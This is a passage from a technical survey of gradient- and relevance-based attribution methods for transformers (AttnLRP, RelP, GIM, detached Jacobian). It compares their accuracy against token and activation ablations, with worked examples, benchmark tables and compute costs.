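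An attention head multiplies weights by value vectors. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, and splits the result equally between queries and keys. For attention score $z_i$ with weight $a_i$, the softmax rule is

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big).$$

If a weight's relevance is the weight times a slope, $R_{a_i} = a_i g_i$, the right-hand side becomes $z_i\, a_i\big(g_i - \sum_k a_k g_k\big)$, which is the attention score times the ordinary derivative of the softmax. AttnLRP therefore keeps the linearisation error of a saturated softmax. Adding the same number to every $z_i$ also changes how the relevance is distributed, even though the head's output stays the same.

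You et al. prove that the equal split also violates implementation invariance. Let $f = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives an output of 24. Computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. Zeroing any one input lowers the output by 24 in either case.

You and colleagues then compared both methods with the effects of actually removing single tokens, which makes their study one of the more relevant for input tokens. Using BERT on two text-classification datasets, SST and IMDB, they found that CP-LRP correlated better with the removal effects than AttnLRP. Holding attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in early ones. They suggest two reasons why softmax propagation goes wrong. It spreads relevance evenly when attention is uniform by default,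 even if the tokens carry no evidence, and its first-order expansion misses large changes in the scores.

This result differs from the usual ranking of the two methods, because AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete groups of highly ranked tokens. The two findings are compatible, since those tests do not measure each token's effect separately.

### RelP

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply LRP to activation patching. Their method, RelP, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with an LRP coefficient $\rho$:

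$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = \delta^\top \rho.$$

The comparison used 100 pairs of prompts that ask the model to identify who receives an object. The second prompt in each pair swapped the giver and the recipient. The researchers patched internal activations (attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream) and measured how the difference between two logits changed. They tested eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B.

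RelP matched real patching more closely than attribution patching did in a range of models, with the largest gains for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The difference was most striking for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the Pearson correlation with the true effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006, or almost no linear relationship, for attribution patching.

A correlation of 0.956 is much stronger evidence than a good deletion score because it compares the estimates with the effects of the same interventions, but it does not guarantee that the estimates are the right size.

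The pattern also fits an untested prediction by Kramár and colleagues that holding the normalisation denominator constant would help mainly when patching the whole residual stream. The evidence is indirect because RelP changes several rules at once. Gains for attention outputs were smaller. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign that self-attention needs better rules, but attribution patching may also have had less error to correct there.

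The residual-stream result is encouraging for input tokens, but swapping names is a milder change than deleting a word or zeroing its embedding. The study does not report separate removals of input tokens.

A second test compared circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of more interpretable units. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those found with ten steps of Integrated Gradients, and its neuron circuits were somewhat more faithful. RelP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

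### GIM and softmax redistribution

The methods so far try to correct slopes that misstate the effect of a given change. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, address redundancy, which can cause what they call attention self-repair. If two positions receive most of a head's attention and carry similar information, suppressing either one moves the attention to the other, and the output barely changes.

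The derivative shows why the gradient is small. Let $a_j$ be the weight on position $j$, and let $g_j$ be the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the attention score $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = a_j \sum_{k \ne j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If two positions carry the same information, $g_j - g_k$ is zero for that pair. The only terms left involve positions with very small weights.

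Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This flattens the attention weights, so positions with different information count for more. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, the derivative of the output with respect to the first score is 0.005. At the temperature of 2 used in GIM, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the same formula gives 0.031.

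Masking the first position alone would lower this head's output only from 0.99 to 0.98, while masking the first two would lower it to zero. The small gradient therefore reasonably describes the effect of removing one position, and GIM departs from it to estimate the effect of removing several together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes a change will affect all the interacting scores.

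GIM also holds normalisation denominators constant and halves the gradient at products, including the product of queries and keys. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the input is $X = 3$, the query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$, so the product is 180. The first-order estimate for setting $X$ to zero is a fall of 360, and halving it gives the correct 180. In this example, halving gives the correct fall only when $X$ is set to zero. If $X$ falls by a tenth to 2.7, the product falls by 34.2, while the ordinary estimate is 36 and the halved one is 18. Edin and colleagues point out that halving is also wrong if a component affects the query but not the key.

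Tests of GIM cover both internal edges and input tokens. On a benchmark for finding circuits, GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the best version of Integrated Gradients and 0.93 for the plain gradient. On a second metric, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM and Integrated Gradients performed about equally well.

For input tokens, they used six classification and question-answering datasets and replaced tokens with a whitespace token. They measured comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency, the loss when only the top-scored tokens remain (lower is better). The table averages their published scores over the six datasets and the five LLaMA and Qwen models with results for all these methods.

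| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The large gap is between the two methods with transformer-specific rules and the other three. Completeness alone did not help much, since Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had about the same comprehensiveness as input times gradient. Edin and colleagues chose GIM's temperature using one model on two of the six datasets, which slightly favours GIM on those two.

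Removing GIM's parts one at a time suggests that accounting for softmax redistribution is not the main reason the method succeeds on input tokens. Averaged over five models and six datasets, comprehensiveness was 0.67 for the full method and 0.66 without the temperature change. It fell to 0.55 with ordinary normalisation gradients and to 0.36 without halving at products. Removing the temperature change affected sufficiency slightly more, worsening it from 0.29 to 0.32. The normalisation rule does not always help. In Qwen-2.5 3B, removing it raised comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets and left the sixth unchanged.

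Edin and colleagues also tested the redistribution effect directly and found self-repair in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. In those cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the separate ablations, and the higher temperature approximated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. Zhang and Wang's criticism of single-layer fixes applies to GIM as well as AtP\*, but GIM aims to estimate a joint ablation, while AtP\* aims to reduce the error for one component.

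### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, takes the idea of holding factors constant to its limit. The method fixes the normalisation denominators, the attention weights and the gates of the feed-forward layers at their current values. In a model without bias terms, every remaining operation is linear, so the output is a sum of one matrix per token multiplied by that token's embedding:

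$$y = \sum_t J_t^{+} x_t.$$

The matrices $J_t^{+}$ form the detached Jacobian. Golden computed them for models from several families, the largest a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In 32-bit arithmetic, the relative error of the reconstructed output was about $10^{-6}$. The ordinary Jacobian does not reconstruct the output accurately, because a nonlinear network's output does not generally equal its Jacobian times its input.

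Such accuracy does not prove that linearisation error has disappeared. Golden states that the reconstruction holds only at the input where the matrices were computed, not in its neighbourhood. Reconstructing one output from one input is also a weak test, because for any nonzero vector $x$ and any target $y$, infinitely many matrices map $x$ to $y$, and they can give different outputs when $x$ changes.

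A gated example shows the consequence for token removal. Let token A control the gate and token B supply the content:

$$f = \mathrm{SiLU}(a)\, b, \qquad a = 4,\ b = 1.$$

The output is 3.93. With the gate fixed, the function becomes $3.93\,b$, which reproduces the output exactly but attributes none of it to A. But removing A sets $a$ to zero and closes the gate, so the output falls to zero, just as it does when B is removed.

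| Method | Change for A | Change for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real removal, one at a time | −3.93 | −3.93 | −7.86 |
| First-order estimate | −4.21 | −3.93 | −8.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, both tokens moving | −2.11 | −1.82 | −3.93 |
| LRP rules used in RelP | −1.96 | −1.96 | −3.93 |
| Detached Jacobian | 0 | −3.93 | −3.93 |

The last three methods account for the whole output, which would fall by 3.93 if both tokens were removed, but each divides it differently. For A, the ordinary gradient is much closer than any of them to the effect of removing A alone. The gradient would be inaccurate if the gate were closed at the original input, because the slope there would be small.

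The detached Jacobian can still describe how the network computed a particular output. Golden uses it to find the directions that contribute most to that output, and in one example many of these directions correspond to words related to the predicted word. But attention heads and gates respond to their input, and the detached Jacobian holds those responses constant, so it cannot predict what happens when the input changes.

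### Costs and guarantees

The methods differ in how much compute they take and in what they guarantee. In this table, $n$ is the number of tokens and $m$ is the number of points on a path.

| Method | Network passes | Guarantee | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, one path | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | Shares sum to the total change as $m$ grows | Input features, edges |
| Integrated Gradients, one token at a time | $nm$ forward, $nm$ backward | Each total approaches the true effect as $m$ grows | Input tokens |
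| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | Contributions sum to the difference from the reference | Input features |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Rules conserve relevance | Input tokens |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | None for the effect of a patch | Internal activations |
| GIM | 2 forward, 1 backward | None for single or joint effects | Edges, input tokens |
| Detached Jacobian | 1 forward, 1 backward per output coordinate | Reproduces the output at the given input | Reconstruction |
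| Single-token ablation | $n+1$ forward | Exact for each token alone | – |

The changed layer rules take little more compute than a Jacobian score, but someone has to choose them for each architecture. Edin and colleagues, for instance, had no AttnLRP results for Gemma because no implementation existed. Path methods need only ordinary gradients and work on any differentiable network. For a 500-token prompt, a 20-point path through the whole input takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes, while ablating the tokens one at a time takes 501 forward passes. However, only the ablations measure the effect of removing each token on its own.
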